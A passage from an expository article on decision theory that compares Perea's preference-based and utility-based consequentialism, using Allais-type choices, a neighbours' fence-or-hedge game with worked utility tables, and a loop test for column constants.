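The changed preferences satisfy both conditions relative to the finer consequence structure. No two cells share a consequence in that structure, so every table is measurable.

The original numbers do little more than illustrate the definitions, because two of the three strategies are weakly dominated. Leaving quietly beats slamming the door in both columns, and slamming the door beats staying, so you rank the strategies in the same order at every belief. Any table with that order in each column represents your preferences. If we raised the 4 to a 7, leaving quietly would beat slamming the door by 2 in one column and by 5 in the other, and no column constants could make the table measurable. But your preferences would be unchanged, and they would still satisfy utility-based consequentialism because the measurable table above represents them.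 Someone who checked only the table with the 7 would wrongly conclude that they violate it.

### Ranking lotteries without expected utility

A person can rank lotteries by a rule that is not linear in the probabilities. The classic evidence comes from a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, described in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023). The first is between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Some people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second, but no utility function for money gives both of these options the higher expected utility.

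To see what happens to such a person in the present framework, give her two acts and four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| **Bold** | nothing | $5 million | $1 million | nothing |

At the belief (1%, 10%, 89%, 0%), the cautious act yields one million for certain, and the bold act yields the lottery with three possible prizes. At the belief (1%, 10%, 0%, 89%), the cautious act yields an 11% chance of one million, and the bold act yields a 10% chance of five million. A person with Allais's preferences chooses the cautious act at the first belief and the bold act at the second. If she makes these choices by ranking all lotteries with a fixed rule, she satisfies preference-based consequentialism, because only the lotteries matter to her.

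But no utility table represents her preferences, even if we let the utilities vary with the state. Both acts yield a million in state 3 and nothing in state 4, so she must be indifferent between them when she is certain of either state. Any table that represents her preferences therefore gives the two acts equal utilities in the third column and equal utilities in the fourth. Moving 89% of the probability from state 3 to state 4 then does not change the difference between their expected utilities, so it cannot reverse her choice. She violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's combination condition.

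Preference-based consequentialism alone does not guarantee a utility table, so it cannot guarantee a utility for each consequence. Perea therefore compares the two conditions among people whose preferences already have an expected utility representation. The remaining question is whether their utilities can depend on consequences alone.

### Probabilistic sophistication

Perea notes that his preference condition resembles *probabilistic sophistication*, which Machina and Schmeidler (1992) introduced in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* to derive a person's probabilities from her choices without assuming or implying that she maximises expected utility. Sarin and Wakker (2000), in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, define it by two conditions. First, there is a probability distribution over the states such that the person chooses between acts on the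 basis of the lotteries they induce. Second, she respects stochastic dominance, which means that she prefers act f to act g if, for every consequence x, f is at least as likely as g to yield something at least as good as x, and for some x it is more likely.

Machina and Schmeidler have to derive probabilities from a single ranking of acts, and they use a method that goes back to Savage. If someone prefers a bet that pays a prize when event A occurs to one that pays the same prize when event B occurs, she presumably thinks A is more likely. When there are only two consequences, every act is a bet of this kind, so she is probabilistically sophisticated if some probability distribution agrees with her preferences among all the bets. Machina and Schmeidler showed that this condition is not enough when there are three or more consequences, because her ranking of the bets does not determine how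 she ranks acts with several different prizes.

They closed this gap with an extra axiom. Sarin and Wakker offer a simpler substitute called *cumulative dominance*. Suppose an agent's bets reveal that, for every consequence x, she thinks f is at least as likely as g to yield x or better. Cumulative dominance requires her to find f at least as good as g, and strictly better if any of those comparisons is strict. Sarin and Wakker anticipate the complaint that this comes close to assuming what they want to prove. They reply that preference conditions should be easy to understand and to test against observable choices.

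Perea asks how the person would rank her acts at every belief, so he does not need to infer her belief. This also lets him describe people who have no probabilities in their actual situation. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, points out that the derivations of Savage, and of Machina and Schmeidler, do not apply to such choices, and he derives probabilities only for a smaller collection of events. Someone who chooses this way might still rank the bets by their lotteries whenever she had a definite belief about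 the urn. She would then satisfy preference-based consequentialism without being probabilistically sophisticated.

Because probabilistic sophistication involves one fixed belief, an observer may be able to refute it without knowing that belief. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes a test that Epstein published in 2000 for people who buy claims to money in different states. Suppose someone buys more money for state t than for state s, although money in state t costs more. If she thought t no more likely than s, she could swap the two amounts and get at least as good a lottery for less. She must therefore think t more likely. If another of her purchases implies that she thinks s more likely, no single belief fits both. Preference-based consequentialism is harder to refute in this way. An observer who sees her rankings at only one belief can test the condition only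 if different acts induce the same lottery at that belief. Otherwise, he needs her rankings at several known beliefs.

The preference condition also contains no requirement of stochastic dominance. Neth cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which the subjects could choose between these two lotteries:

| | Prizes |
|---|---|
| **Lottery A** | 5% chance of $12, 5% chance of $14, 90% chance of $96 |
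| **Lottery B** | 10% chance of $12, 5% chance of $90, 85% chance of $96 |

Lottery A stochastically dominates lottery B. It is more likely to pay at least $14 and at least $96, and as likely to pay at least $90. Most of the subjects nevertheless chose B, and Neth suspects that they relied on quick but imperfect rules of thumb. A person who likes money and prefers B to A is not probabilistically sophisticated. She could still satisfy preference-based consequentialism, provided that she preferred B whenever an act of hers induced B and another induced A. (Simon Grant developed a version of probabilistic sophistication without this kind of monotonicity in 1995, and Perea mentions it alongside Machina and Schmeidler's.)

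The difference that matters most for the three-player game below is in which acts the person ranks. Machina and Schmeidler follow Savage in letting her rank acts that assign consequences to states in any way. If the states are finely enough divided, she has an act for every lottery under her single belief, so her ranking of acts becomes a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (2021) describes this as a uniform method of reducing any act to a lottery, so her preferences over lotteries determine all her preferences over acts.

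A player in a game can rank only her own strategies. At each belief, these strategies correspond to a few lotteries that she can compare, and the lotteries vary with the belief. Perea's condition requires her to rank two lotteries the same way whenever the same pair comes up again, but in some games no pair comes up more than once.

### A three-player game in which no pair of lotteries recurs

Perea presents such a game in abstract form, but we can attach a story to it. Ann and her neighbour Bob disagree about whether to divide their gardens with a fence or a hedge. Ann moves first, and can either refer the dispute to Carol, an arbitrator, or negotiate with Bob. If she negotiates, she and Bob each write down "fence" or "hedge" at the same time. If they write the same word, the dispute ends. Otherwise it goes to Carol. Carol chooses a fence or a hedge without knowing whether Ann referred the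 dispute to her or the negotiation failed, or, if it failed, who wrote which word.

Ann has three strategies: negotiate and propose a fence, negotiate and propose a hedge, or refer. The states are the combinations of what Bob would write and what Carol would decide. With terminal histories as consequences, Ann's decision table looks like this:

| | Bob fence, Carol fence | Bob hedge, Carol fence | Bob fence, Carol hedge | Bob hedge, Carol hedge |
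|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose fence** | z1 | z3 | z1 | z4 |
| **Propose hedge** | z5 | z2 | z6 | z2 |
| **Refer** | z7 | z7 | z8 | z8 |

History z1 ends with an agreed fence and z2 with an agreed hedge. Histories z7 and z8 end with a fence and a hedge, respectively, after a referral. In the other four histories, negotiation fails and Carol decides.

Let p1, p2, p3 and p4 be the probabilities that Ann gives to the four columns, from left to right. Her strategies induce these lotteries:

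| | Induced lottery |
|---|---|
| **Propose fence** | z1 with probability p1 + p3, z3 with p2, z4 with p4 |
| **Propose hedge** | z2 with probability p2 + p4, z5 with p1, z6 with p3 |
| **Refer** | z7 with probability p1 + p2, z8 with p3 + p4 |

No single lottery determines Ann's whole belief. The lottery for referring the dispute, for example, depends on what she expects of Carol but not on what she expects of Bob. Any two of the lotteries together do determine it. From the lotteries for proposing a fence and for referring, we can read off p2 and p4 as the probabilities of z3 and z4. We then subtract p2 from the probability of z7 to get p1, and p4 from the probability of z8 to get p3. The same method works for proposing a hedge and referring, except that we start with p1 and p3. The lotteries for the two proposals give p1, p2, p3 and p4 directly, as the probabilities of z5, z3, z6 and z4.

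A lottery also determines which strategy induced it, because no terminal history appears in more than one row. The preference condition therefore applies to two comparisons only if both involve the same strategies. If Ann is comparing two different strategies, the beliefs must also be the same. The condition then holds automatically, because it only requires her to rank the two strategies at a belief the way she already ranks them at that belief.

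Preference-based consequentialism therefore excludes no preferences in this game. Perea states the result for preferences that have an expected utility representation and no weakly dominated strategies, but the argument uses neither assumption. Ann could rank her strategies in any way at each belief and still satisfy the condition.

Utility-based consequentialism does exclude some preferences, including those that Perea represents with this table:

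| | Bob fence, Carol fence | Bob hedge, Carol fence | Bob fence, Carol hedge | Bob hedge, Carol hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose fence** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Propose hedge** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Refer** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann is always indifferent between proposing a hedge and referring. Proposing a fence has an expected utility of p3 − p1, so she prefers it to the other two when p3 > p1 and likes it least when p1 > p3. None of her strategies is weakly dominated.

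Suppose that some list w of utilities for the terminal histories represented these preferences. Her rankings when she is certain of the state would then tell us the following:

- If Bob would write "hedge" and Carol would choose a fence, Ann is indifferent between referring and proposing a hedge, so w(z7) = w(z2).
- If Bob would write "hedge" and Carol would choose a hedge, she is again indifferent between them, so w(z2) = w(z8).
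- If Bob would write "fence" and Carol would choose a fence, she prefers referring to proposing a fence, so w(z7) > w(z1).
- If Bob would write "fence" and Carol would choose a hedge, she prefers proposing a fence to referring, so w(z1) > w(z8).

The two equalities imply that z7 and z8 have the same utility, but the two inequalities imply that z7 has a higher utility than z8. So there is no such list, and Ann satisfies preference-based but not utility-based consequentialism.

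Ann's ranking of her strategies is transitive at every belief. A cycle appears only when we combine the comparisons of consequences that we infer from her rankings at four different beliefs.

Perea explains the gap between the conditions in terms of preference intensity. If utility depends only on the terminal history, then

[w(z7) − w(z2)] + [w(z2) − w(z8)] = [w(z7) − w(z1)] + [w(z1) − w(z8)],

since both sides equal w(z7) − w(z8). Each bracket is also the utility difference between two of Ann's strategies in one of the four states, so we can compare the two sides in any table that represents her preferences. In Perea's table the left side is 0 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1. If we filled the twelve cells with numbers at random and kept only the tables without weakly dominated strategies, the two sides would almost never be equal, and almost every table we kept would represent preferences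 that violate utility-based consequentialism. (When a strategy is weakly dominated, unequal sides need not show a violation, as with the 7 in the quarrel.) The counterexample does not depend on a careful choice of numbers.

Taken at face value, the table describes someone who cares what Carol would have done. When Ann and Bob agree on a fence, Carol never hears of the dispute, but Ann still gets 1 if Carol would have imposed a hedge and −1 if Carol would have chosen a fence anyway. Perhaps Ann is relieved in the first case and annoyed in the second that she bothered to negotiate.

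Adding constants to the columns can change where this concern appears, but cannot remove it. If we add 1 to the first column and subtract 1 from the third, an agreed fence has utility 0 whatever Carol would have done, but a fence after a referral has utility 1 if Bob would have accepted a fence and 0 if he would not have.

This is the same sort of concern as wanting to slam the door because Barbara would have shouted. The preference condition rules it out in the quarrel but cannot do so in the neighbours' dispute. There, two of Ann's lotteries already contain everything she believes, so a preference that depends on her belief in any way formally depends on her lotteries.

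### What a single ranking of lotteries would add

In Perea's example, Ann's preferences among sure consequences contain a cycle. Adding a requirement that rules out such cycles would not close the gap between the preference condition and the utility condition, as the variant in the table below shows. The numbers and the calculation are not a published result, but readers can check them by hand.

| | Bob fence, Carol fence | Bob hedge, Carol fence | Bob fence, Carol hedge | Bob hedge, Carol hedge |
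|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose fence** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Propose hedge** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Refer** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Again, no strategy is weakly dominated. When Ann is certain of the state, she ranks z3, z5 and z7 equal best and z4, z6 and z8 equal worst, with the agreed fence z1 and the agreed hedge z2 in between. This ordering is coherent, and she never compares z1 and z2 directly because no state offers her a choice between them.

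Now consider three lotteries:

- F gives z1 with probability 1/2, z3 with probability 3/8 and z4 with probability 1/8.
- H gives z2 with probability 1/2, z5 with probability 3/8 and z6 with probability 1/8.
- R gives z7 with probability 5/8 and z8 with probability 3/8.

Ann can induce F only by proposing a fence, H only by proposing a hedge, and R only by referring. Each pair of these lotteries is on offer together at exactly one belief:

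| Belief (p1, p2, p3, p4) | Lotteries on offer | Expected utilities | Ann's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 3/8, 1/4, 1/8) | F and R | 0 and 0 | indifferent |
| (3/8, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4) | H and R | 0 and 0 | indifferent |
| (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8) | F and H | −1/2 and −1/4 | prefers H |

Ann is indifferent between F and R and between H and R, but she prefers H to F, so no single transitive ranking of all lotteries fits her preferences. Any list of utilities for terminal histories would produce such a ranking, so no list represents her preferences. Yet she satisfies preference-based consequentialism, because that condition compares lotteries only within a single belief and does not restrict how her preferences in the three rows of the table relate to each other.

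The conflict comes from the intensities. The last belief in the table is the first with 1/8 of the probability moved from "Bob fence, Carol hedge" to "Bob fence, Carol fence". Proposing a fence still induces F, but referring now leads to z7 with probability 3/4 instead of 5/8. In the fence row, the utilities of those two states differ by 4, so the shift lowers the expected utility of proposing a fence by 1/2 relative to that of referring.

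Moving from the middle belief to the last shifts probability 1/8 from "Bob hedge, Carol hedge" to "Bob hedge, Carol fence". Proposing a hedge still induces H, and the lottery from referring improves exactly as before. This time the utilities in the hedge row differ by only 2, so the expected utility of proposing a hedge falls by 1/4. The same improvement in the lottery from referring is thus worth twice as much against an agreed fence as against an agreed hedge, so there is no single amount by which Ann prefers z7 to z8.

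Stochastic dominance would also rule out her preferences, and two beliefs are enough to show this. Suppose Ann is sure that Carol would choose a hedge and thinks Bob equally likely to write either word. Proposing a fence then gives her even chances of z1 and z4, and proposing a hedge gives her even chances of z2 and z6. She is indifferent between z4 and z6 but prefers to propose a fence (1 against 1/2), so she seems to prefer z1 to z2. If she is instead sure that Carol would choose a fence, proposing a fence gives her even chances of z1 and z3, and proposing a hedge gives her even chances of z2 and z5. She is indifferent between z3 and z5 but now prefers to propose a hedge (−1/2 against −1), so she seems to prefer z2 to z1. However we fill in her missing comparison between z1 and z2, she violates stochastic dominance at one or both of these beliefs.

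Perea calls his preference condition a faithful translation of the original idea of consequentialism and concludes that requiring utilities at terminal histories can be stronger than that idea. In his favour, Ann never has to choose between a lottery at one belief and a lottery at another. A ranking of all lotteries includes comparisons she could never face under any belief with any pair of her strategies, and it is not obvious that a consequentialist must have views on them.

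But in Perea's informal statement of consequentialism, a person evaluates an act by looking only at the consequences that act may induce. Suppose this means that each act has a value that depends only on its own lottery, and that the person prefers the act with the higher value. She then has one transitive ranking of lotteries across all beliefs. The person with Allais's preferences can meet this standard, although she has no utility table. Ann cannot, because the values of F and H would both have to equal that of R. On this reading, preference-based consequentialism is weaker than the idea it is meant to express, and a consequentialist already accepts part of what utilities at terminal histories add.

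## Testing whether utility can depend only on consequences

In the neighbours' dispute, four of Ann's comparisons contradicted each other, so no list of utilities for terminal histories could fit her preferences. In a larger game, we need a systematic way to find such contradictions or show that there are none. We can start from a utility table that represents the player's preferences and check whether adding a separate constant to each column can make the utilities depend only on consequences.

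### Column constants as unknowns

Write k(s) for the constant that we add to the column for state s. Suppose that act a yields the same consequence in state s as act b yields in state t. A measurable table has the same number in these two cells, so we need

u(a, s) + k(s) = u(b, t) + k(t), which means that k(t) − k(s) = u(a, s) − u(b, t).

We can read the right-hand side off the table, so each pair of cells with the same consequence determines how much one column constant must exceed another. We call this number a *demand* on the constants.

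In the quarrel with Barbara, the two utilities differ by 1 both for slamming the door (3 and 2) and for leaving quietly (5 and 4), so one pair of constants works for both acts. When we changed the 3 to a 6, the difference for slamming the door became 4 while the difference for leaving quietly stayed at 1, so no pair of constants could work for both.

Two cells in the same column may also have the same consequence. Then s and t are the same state, so the same constant is added to both entries. No constant can make the entries equal unless they already are.

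### The loop test

We can draw each state as a point and each demand as a link between two points. Following a link from s to t adds the demand u(a, s) − u(b, t), and following it backwards subtracts it. Column constants that meet all the demands exist exactly when the demands sum to zero around every closed loop. This is a calculation, not a published theorem about consequentialism, but the proof is short.

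Suppose suitable constants exist. The demands round a loop through three states are then k(s2) − k(s1), k(s3) − k(s2) and k(s1) − k(s3), which sum to zero, and the same holds for a loop of any length. Conversely, suppose the demands round every loop sum to zero. We pick a state, give it the constant 0, and give each state we can reach from it the sum of the demands along the way. Going out along one route to a state and back along another makes a loop, so both routes give that state the same constant. States we cannot reach belong to a separate piece of the drawing, where we start again with a new 0.

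In the quarrel example, two links join the same two points, one for slamming the door and one for leaving quietly. Going out along the first and back along the second gives 1 − 1 = 0 with the original utilities, and 4 − 1 = 3 with the utility changed to 6.

We only have to check some of the loops. In each piece, we choose links that connect all the points without forming a loop. Each remaining link, added on its own to the chosen links, closes one loop. If all these loops sum to zero, so does every other loop in the piece.

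Game theorists use a similar test to find out whether a game has a potential, which is a single function on strategy profiles that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever she alone switches strategy. *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) uses Monderer and Shapley's theorem that a game has a potential exactly when these payoff changes sum to zero around every closed loop of four profiles. Short loops are enough because players can switch strategies freely, which lets us break longer loops into short ones. In our drawing, two states are linked only if they share a consequence, so ten states might form a single ring that we would have to check as a whole.

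If a table passes the test, utility can depend only on consequences, because adding the constants gives a measurable table for the same preferences. Failing the test rules this out only if every other table for those preferences can be obtained by multiplying all the entries by one positive number and adding a constant to each column. Those changes multiply every loop sum by that same number, so a nonzero sum stays nonzero. If the preferences also allow other tables, one of those may pass. In the quarrel, replacing the 4 with a 7 gave a table that fails, though it represented the same preferences as a measurable one.

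### Links in the neighbours' dispute

Suppose that Ann's preferences have the following utilities, with the terminal history in brackets:

| | State 1: Bob fence, Carol fence | State 2: Bob hedge, Carol fence | State 3: Bob fence, Carol hedge | State 4: Bob hedge, Carol hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose fence** | 5 (z1) | 0 (z3) | 6 (z1) | 3 (z4) |
| **Propose hedge** | 2 (z5) | 1 (z2) | 1 (z6) | 6 (z2) |
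| **Refer** | 4 (z7) | 2 (z7) | 2 (z8) | 4 (z8) |

No strategy is weakly dominated, and the table is not measurable. An agreed fence, for example, has utility 5 in one state and 6 in another. Four terminal histories appear twice, and each of them gives a demand:

| Terminal history | Strategy | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| z7 | Refer | k(2) − k(1) = 4 − 2 = 2 |
| z1 | Propose fence | k(3) − k(1) = 5 − 6 = −1 |
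| z2 | Propose hedge | k(4) − k(2) = 1 − 6 = −5 |
| z8 | Refer | k(4) − k(3) = 2 − 4 = −2 |

The links form a square, with two routes from state 1 to state 4. The route through state 2 gives 2 − 5 = −3, and the route through state 3 gives −1 − 2 = −3. The sum around the square is therefore zero, so suitable constants exist. With the utilities of the earlier counterexample, the two routes give 0 and −2, so no suitable constants exist.

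### Outcome-equivalent strategies and additive intensities

Perea states his theorem in terms of two conditions on the player's preferences and the utility differences that represent them, rather than in terms of column constants.

A player *respects outcome-equivalent strategies* if she is indifferent between two of her strategies whenever she is certain that both lead to the same consequence given her opponents' strategies. Suppose Barbara is certain you will leave quietly. Whether she plans to shout if you stay then has no effect on the sequence of moves, so she must be indifferent between her two strategies. She violates the condition if she would rather be the kind of friend who wasn't going to shout. The condition applies to two cells in one column that have the same consequence. It does not mention utilities, and Perea took it from *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility*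 (2025), his study of players whose preferences need not fit the expected utility formula.

The other condition is that the player has *additive preference intensities on consequences*. Informally, the intensity with which she prefers x to y, plus the intensity with which she prefers y to z, should equal the intensity with which she prefers x to z. We measure the intensity between two consequences by finding a state in which two strategies yield them and taking the difference between the strategies' utilities in that state's column.

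No state offers Ann a choice between z7 and z8, but we can compare them indirectly in two ways:

- By way of the agreed hedge, she prefers z7 to z2 with intensity 2 − 1 = 1 in state 2, and z2 to z8 with intensity 6 − 4 = 2 in state 4. The total is 3.
- By way of the agreed fence, she prefers z7 to z1 with intensity 4 − 5 = −1 in state 1, and z1 to z8 with intensity 6 − 2 = 4 in state 3. The total is again 3.

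Perea's condition is that all such indirect comparisons agree. His formal definition applies to any two routes between the same two states. Each step of a route joins two states in which some strategy yields the same consequence, and at each state between two steps, the player compares two consequences. The intensities along both routes must add up to the same total, once we include the comparisons at the two states where the routes meet.

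This is the loop test in another form. Take a loop through states s1, s2, …, sn and back to s1, where act a(i) yields the same consequence in state s(i) as in the next state, s(i+1). The demands round the loop add up to

Σ [u(a(i), s(i)) − u(a(i), s(i+1))] = Σ [u(a(i), s(i)) − u(a(i−1), s(i))].

Both sums contain the same utilities with the same signs. Each bracket on the left compares one act in two states. We can change such a difference by adding a column constant, so we can't learn anything about the player from it alone. The brackets on the right each compare two acts in one state, so they are preference intensities. Setting the right-hand sum to zero and moving the terms for one of the two routes to the other side gives Perea's condition.

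The simplest case is a loop of two links, as in the quarrel. You can compare slamming the door with leaving quietly in two states, one where Barbara would have shouted and one where she would not. Additivity requires your preference to be equally strong in both. The original utilities meet this requirement, since you prefer leaving quietly by 5 − 3 = 2 in one state and by 4 − 2 = 2 in the other.

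Perea's Theorem 4.1 applies when consequences are terminal histories, the player has no weakly dominated strategies, and her preferences have an expected utility representation. Under these conditions, her preferences satisfy utility-based consequentialism exactly when she respects outcome-equivalent strategies and has additive preference intensities on consequences.

The additivity condition is less direct than it looks, because we need a utility table to state it. Perea treats it as a property of the preferences themselves, on the ground that utility differences are unique up to a common factor when no strategy is weakly dominated. As in the case of the three bets on a coin, this can fail if all the strategies tie at the same beliefs. Suppose Ann has these utilities:

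| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose fence** | −2 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Propose hedge** | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Refer** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both indirect comparisons of z7 with z8 give 4, so her intensities are additive. Multiplying the first row by 3/2 changes no ranking, because proposing a fence still has a larger expected utility than proposing a hedge exactly when both beat referring. But the comparison by way of the agreed fence now gives 6, while the other still gives 4. The theorem remains true if we take additivity to mean that at least one table for her preferences passes. It then doesn't need the assumption about weakly dominated strategies, which is only needed to judge the preferences from a single table.

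### The transformation, column by column

Perea shows that the two conditions are sufficient by giving a procedure that turns any table for the preferences into a measurable one. He demonstrates it on the three-player game, using letters in place of utilities. The steps below apply the procedure to the numbers from Ann's first table in this section.

1. Leave the column for state 1 as it is: 5, 2 and 4.
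2. Referring leads to z7 in states 1 and 2, with utility 4 in the first and 2 in the second. Add 2 to the whole column for state 2, which becomes 2, 3 and 4.
3. Proposing a fence leads to z1 in states 1 and 3, with utilities 5 and 6. Subtract 1 from the column for state 3, which becomes 5, 0 and 1.
4. Proposing a hedge leads to z2 in states 2 and 4. Its utility in state 2 is now 3, and in state 4 it is still 6. Subtract 3 from the column for state 4, which becomes 0, 3 and 1.

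The result is

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose fence** | 5 (z1) | 2 (z3) | 5 (z1) | 0 (z4) |
| **Propose hedge** | 2 (z5) | 3 (z2) | 0 (z6) | 3 (z2) |
| **Refer** | 4 (z7) | 4 (z7) | 1 (z8) | 1 (z8) |

The procedure itself made the entries for z7, z1 and z2 equal. It never used z8, whose two entries are equal only because Ann's intensities are additive.

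If we raise the utility of proposing a hedge in state 4 from 6 to 7, the first three steps stay the same, but in the last we have to subtract 4, which leaves referring with utility 0 in state 4 and 1 in state 3. The two entries for z8 then differ by 1. The indirect comparisons of z7 with z8 also differ by 1, because the one through the agreed hedge gives 4 and the other still gives 3. If we did the columns in another order, the entries for z8 might agree, but another terminal history would then have two different utilities.

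In general, once we have finished a column p, we choose an unfinished column s for which some strategy b leads to the same terminal history in both. We then set

v(a, s) = u(a, s) + [v(b, p) − u(b, s)]

for every strategy a. The bracket doesn't depend on a, so it is a column constant, and the new table v represents the same preferences as u. When no unfinished column has a link to a finished one, we leave any unfinished column as it is and continue from there.

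Each such fresh start leaves a constant undetermined. In Ann's game, all four states are connected, so once we choose a zero and a unit, her preferences determine the utility of every terminal history. If the states formed two separate pieces, we could add the same constant to the utilities of all the terminal histories in one piece without changing any ranking. Asking whether the player prefers a terminal history in one piece to one in the other would then make no sense.

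Perea only needs links between columns in which the opponents' strategies differ at one information set, apart from any later differences that follow from it. If a strategy leads to the same terminal history z against two combinations of opponents' strategies, the combinations can differ only at information sets that the moves leading to z never reach. We can therefore turn one combination into the other by changing the strategies at one information set at a time, and the game still ends at z after every change. For example, if Ann could also drop the matter at once, the game would end the same way in all four states. States 1 and 4, where Bob and Carol both act differently, would then be linked directly, but we could replace that link with one from state 1 to state 2 and another from state 2 to state 4.

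### Additivity within pairs of strategies

Under the same assumptions, Theorem 4.2 describes preference-based consequentialism. A player satisfies it exactly when she respects outcome-equivalent strategies and her intensities are additive within each pair of strategies considered in isolation. In the drawing, we pick two strategies, erase the links that belong to all the others, and test the loops that remain. We repeat this for every pair.

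In Ann's game, the square uses all three strategies. The links for referring and proposing a fence form a chain through states 2, 1, 3 and 4, and those for referring and proposing a hedge form a chain through states 1, 2, 4 and 3. The two proposals have one link each, and these links share no state. No pair of strategies produces a loop, so the pairwise condition excludes no preferences. This agrees with the earlier finding that every preference Ann might have in this game satisfies preference-based consequentialism.

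It may seem surprising that pairs are enough, because the definition of preference-based consequentialism can involve four strategies at once. Suppose that a at belief β induces the same lottery as a′ at β′, and that b at β induces the same lottery as b′ at β′. When the consequences are terminal histories, Perea shows that a must induce this same lottery at β′ too, and so must b. We can then go from one comparison to the other in steps that involve two strategies each:

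- Within the pair a and b, both lotteries are the same at β as at β′, so the player ranks a and b the same way at both beliefs.
- At β′, a and a′ induce the same lottery, so she is indifferent between them.
- At β′, b and b′ also induce the same lottery, so she is indifferent between these two as well.

By transitivity, she ranks a′ and b′ at β′ the same way she ranks a and b at β. Conversely, preference-based consequentialism makes the intensities additive within each pair, because Perea's result shows that the two forms of consequentialism coincide for a player with only two strategies.

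Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 together imply that a player satisfies the preference condition exactly when, for every pair of her strategies, some list of utilities for terminal histories represents her ranking of the two. But there may be no single list that represents her rankings of all the pairs.

Ann's utilities with the 7 show how merging fails. For the pair "propose fence" and "refer", the constants 0, 2, −1 and −3 give a measurable table in which z7 has utility 4 and z8 has 1, a gap of 3. For the pair "propose hedge" and "refer", the constants 0, 2, −2 and −4 also give a measurable table, but z7 has utility 4 and z8 has 0, a gap of 4.

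Multiplying the second list by 3/4 makes the gap 3 in both lists, but the merged table then misrepresents Ann's ranking of the two proposals. Her rankings within each of the two pairs remain correct, because changing a list's unit doesn't affect how it ranks two strategies. Suppose she is certain that Carol would choose a fence. With Ann's actual utilities, proposing a fence beats proposing a hedge by 3 if Bob would write "fence" and loses by 1 if he would write "hedge", so the proposals tie when the probability that he would write "fence" is 1/4. In the merged table, these differences are 2.5 and 1.25, so the tie moves to 1/3. At any probability between 1/4 and 1/3, the merged table gives the wrong ranking. We can't change the unit of just one list because Ann's ties between the proposals have already fixed the relative scale of the two lists, just as the stallholder's third tie fixed the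 relative scale of the other two.

A similar problem arises in statistics. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) study how to combine many paired comparisons, for instance between films, into one ranking. They draw the films as points and write on each link how strongly viewers prefer one film to the other. Giving each film a single score accounts for all these numbers only if each number is the difference between the scores of the two linked films. They distinguish inconsistencies that already appear among three films from those that appear only around longer loops. Ann's preferences likewise look consistent in every small part but are inconsistent as a whole.

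The comparison has limits. Jiang and colleagues point out that inconsistencies can be real features of the data, since a majority may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, as may one person who judges by several criteria. Ann's preferences among her strategies contain no such cycle. They are inconsistent only if we assume that the intensities we measure in different states depend on the consequences alone.

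### Why the theorems need terminal histories

Perea's two conditions relate cells in the same row or the same column. Respect of outcome-equivalent strategies concerns two strategies in the same state, and additivity uses steps in which one strategy yields the same consequence in two states. Neither condition directly covers two cells that have the same consequence but lie in different rows and different columns.

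With terminal histories, this doesn't matter. Suppose that a against s and b against t both end at z. Each of a and b must contain all the player's own moves on the way to z, and each of s and t must contain all the opponents' moves. So a against t also ends at z, and so does b against s. We can therefore split the demand between the two original cells into

u(a, s) − u(b, t) = [u(a, s) − u(a, t)] + [u(a, t) − u(b, t)].

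The first bracket is a demand within a row. The second compares two cells in the same column that lead to the same terminal history, so it is zero if the player respects outcome-equivalent strategies. Every demand is then the same as one within a row, and the two conditions together cover all demands.

Gurvich (2017), in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*, calls a game form *rectangular* if swapping strategies between two profiles with the same outcome never changes that outcome. He reports a theorem that a game form comes from a tree with perfect information exactly when it is rectangular and *tight*. A game form is tight if, whenever a group of players cannot guarantee an outcome in a given set, the remaining players can guarantee one outside it. Games with simultaneous moves need not be tight. If two people write down "fence" or "hedge" at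 the same time, neither can guarantee that the words match or that they differ. The argument about swapping strategies still works for such games, because it depends only on the moves leading to z, not on what the players know when they make them. Perea's theorems can therefore cover games with simultaneous moves and hidden information.

If the consequences are not terminal histories, the argument can break down. Consider someone who may bet on heads or on tails for a single prize:

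| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on heads** | prize: 3 | nothing: 0 |
| **Bet on tails** | nothing: 0 | prize: 1 |

Neither bet is weakly dominated. Each row and each column contains the prize once and "nothing" once. No consequence appears twice within a row or column, so both of Perea's conditions hold trivially.

The prize appears in two diagonally opposite cells, so the constant for tails must exceed the constant for heads by 3 − 1 = 2. The other two cells both give nothing, so the same difference must also be 0 − 0 = 0. The loop through both links sums to 2 rather than 0, so the test fails. Because there are only two acts, utility differences are unique up to a common factor, so no other table passes the test either.

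Her preferences violate preference-based consequentialism too. At even odds, both bets give her a 50% chance of the prize, so she should be indifferent between them. But betting on heads has an expected utility of 1.5 and betting on tails has 0.5. She is indifferent only when the chance of heads is 1/4. Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 would both be false if we allowed this consequence structure.

To repair the additivity condition, we have to include the diagonal links. Suppose a(i) yields the same consequence in state s(i) as b(i) yields in the next state round a loop. The demands then add up to

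Σ [u(a(i), s(i)) − u(b(i), s(i+1))] = Σ [u(a(i), s(i)) − u(b(i−1), s(i))],

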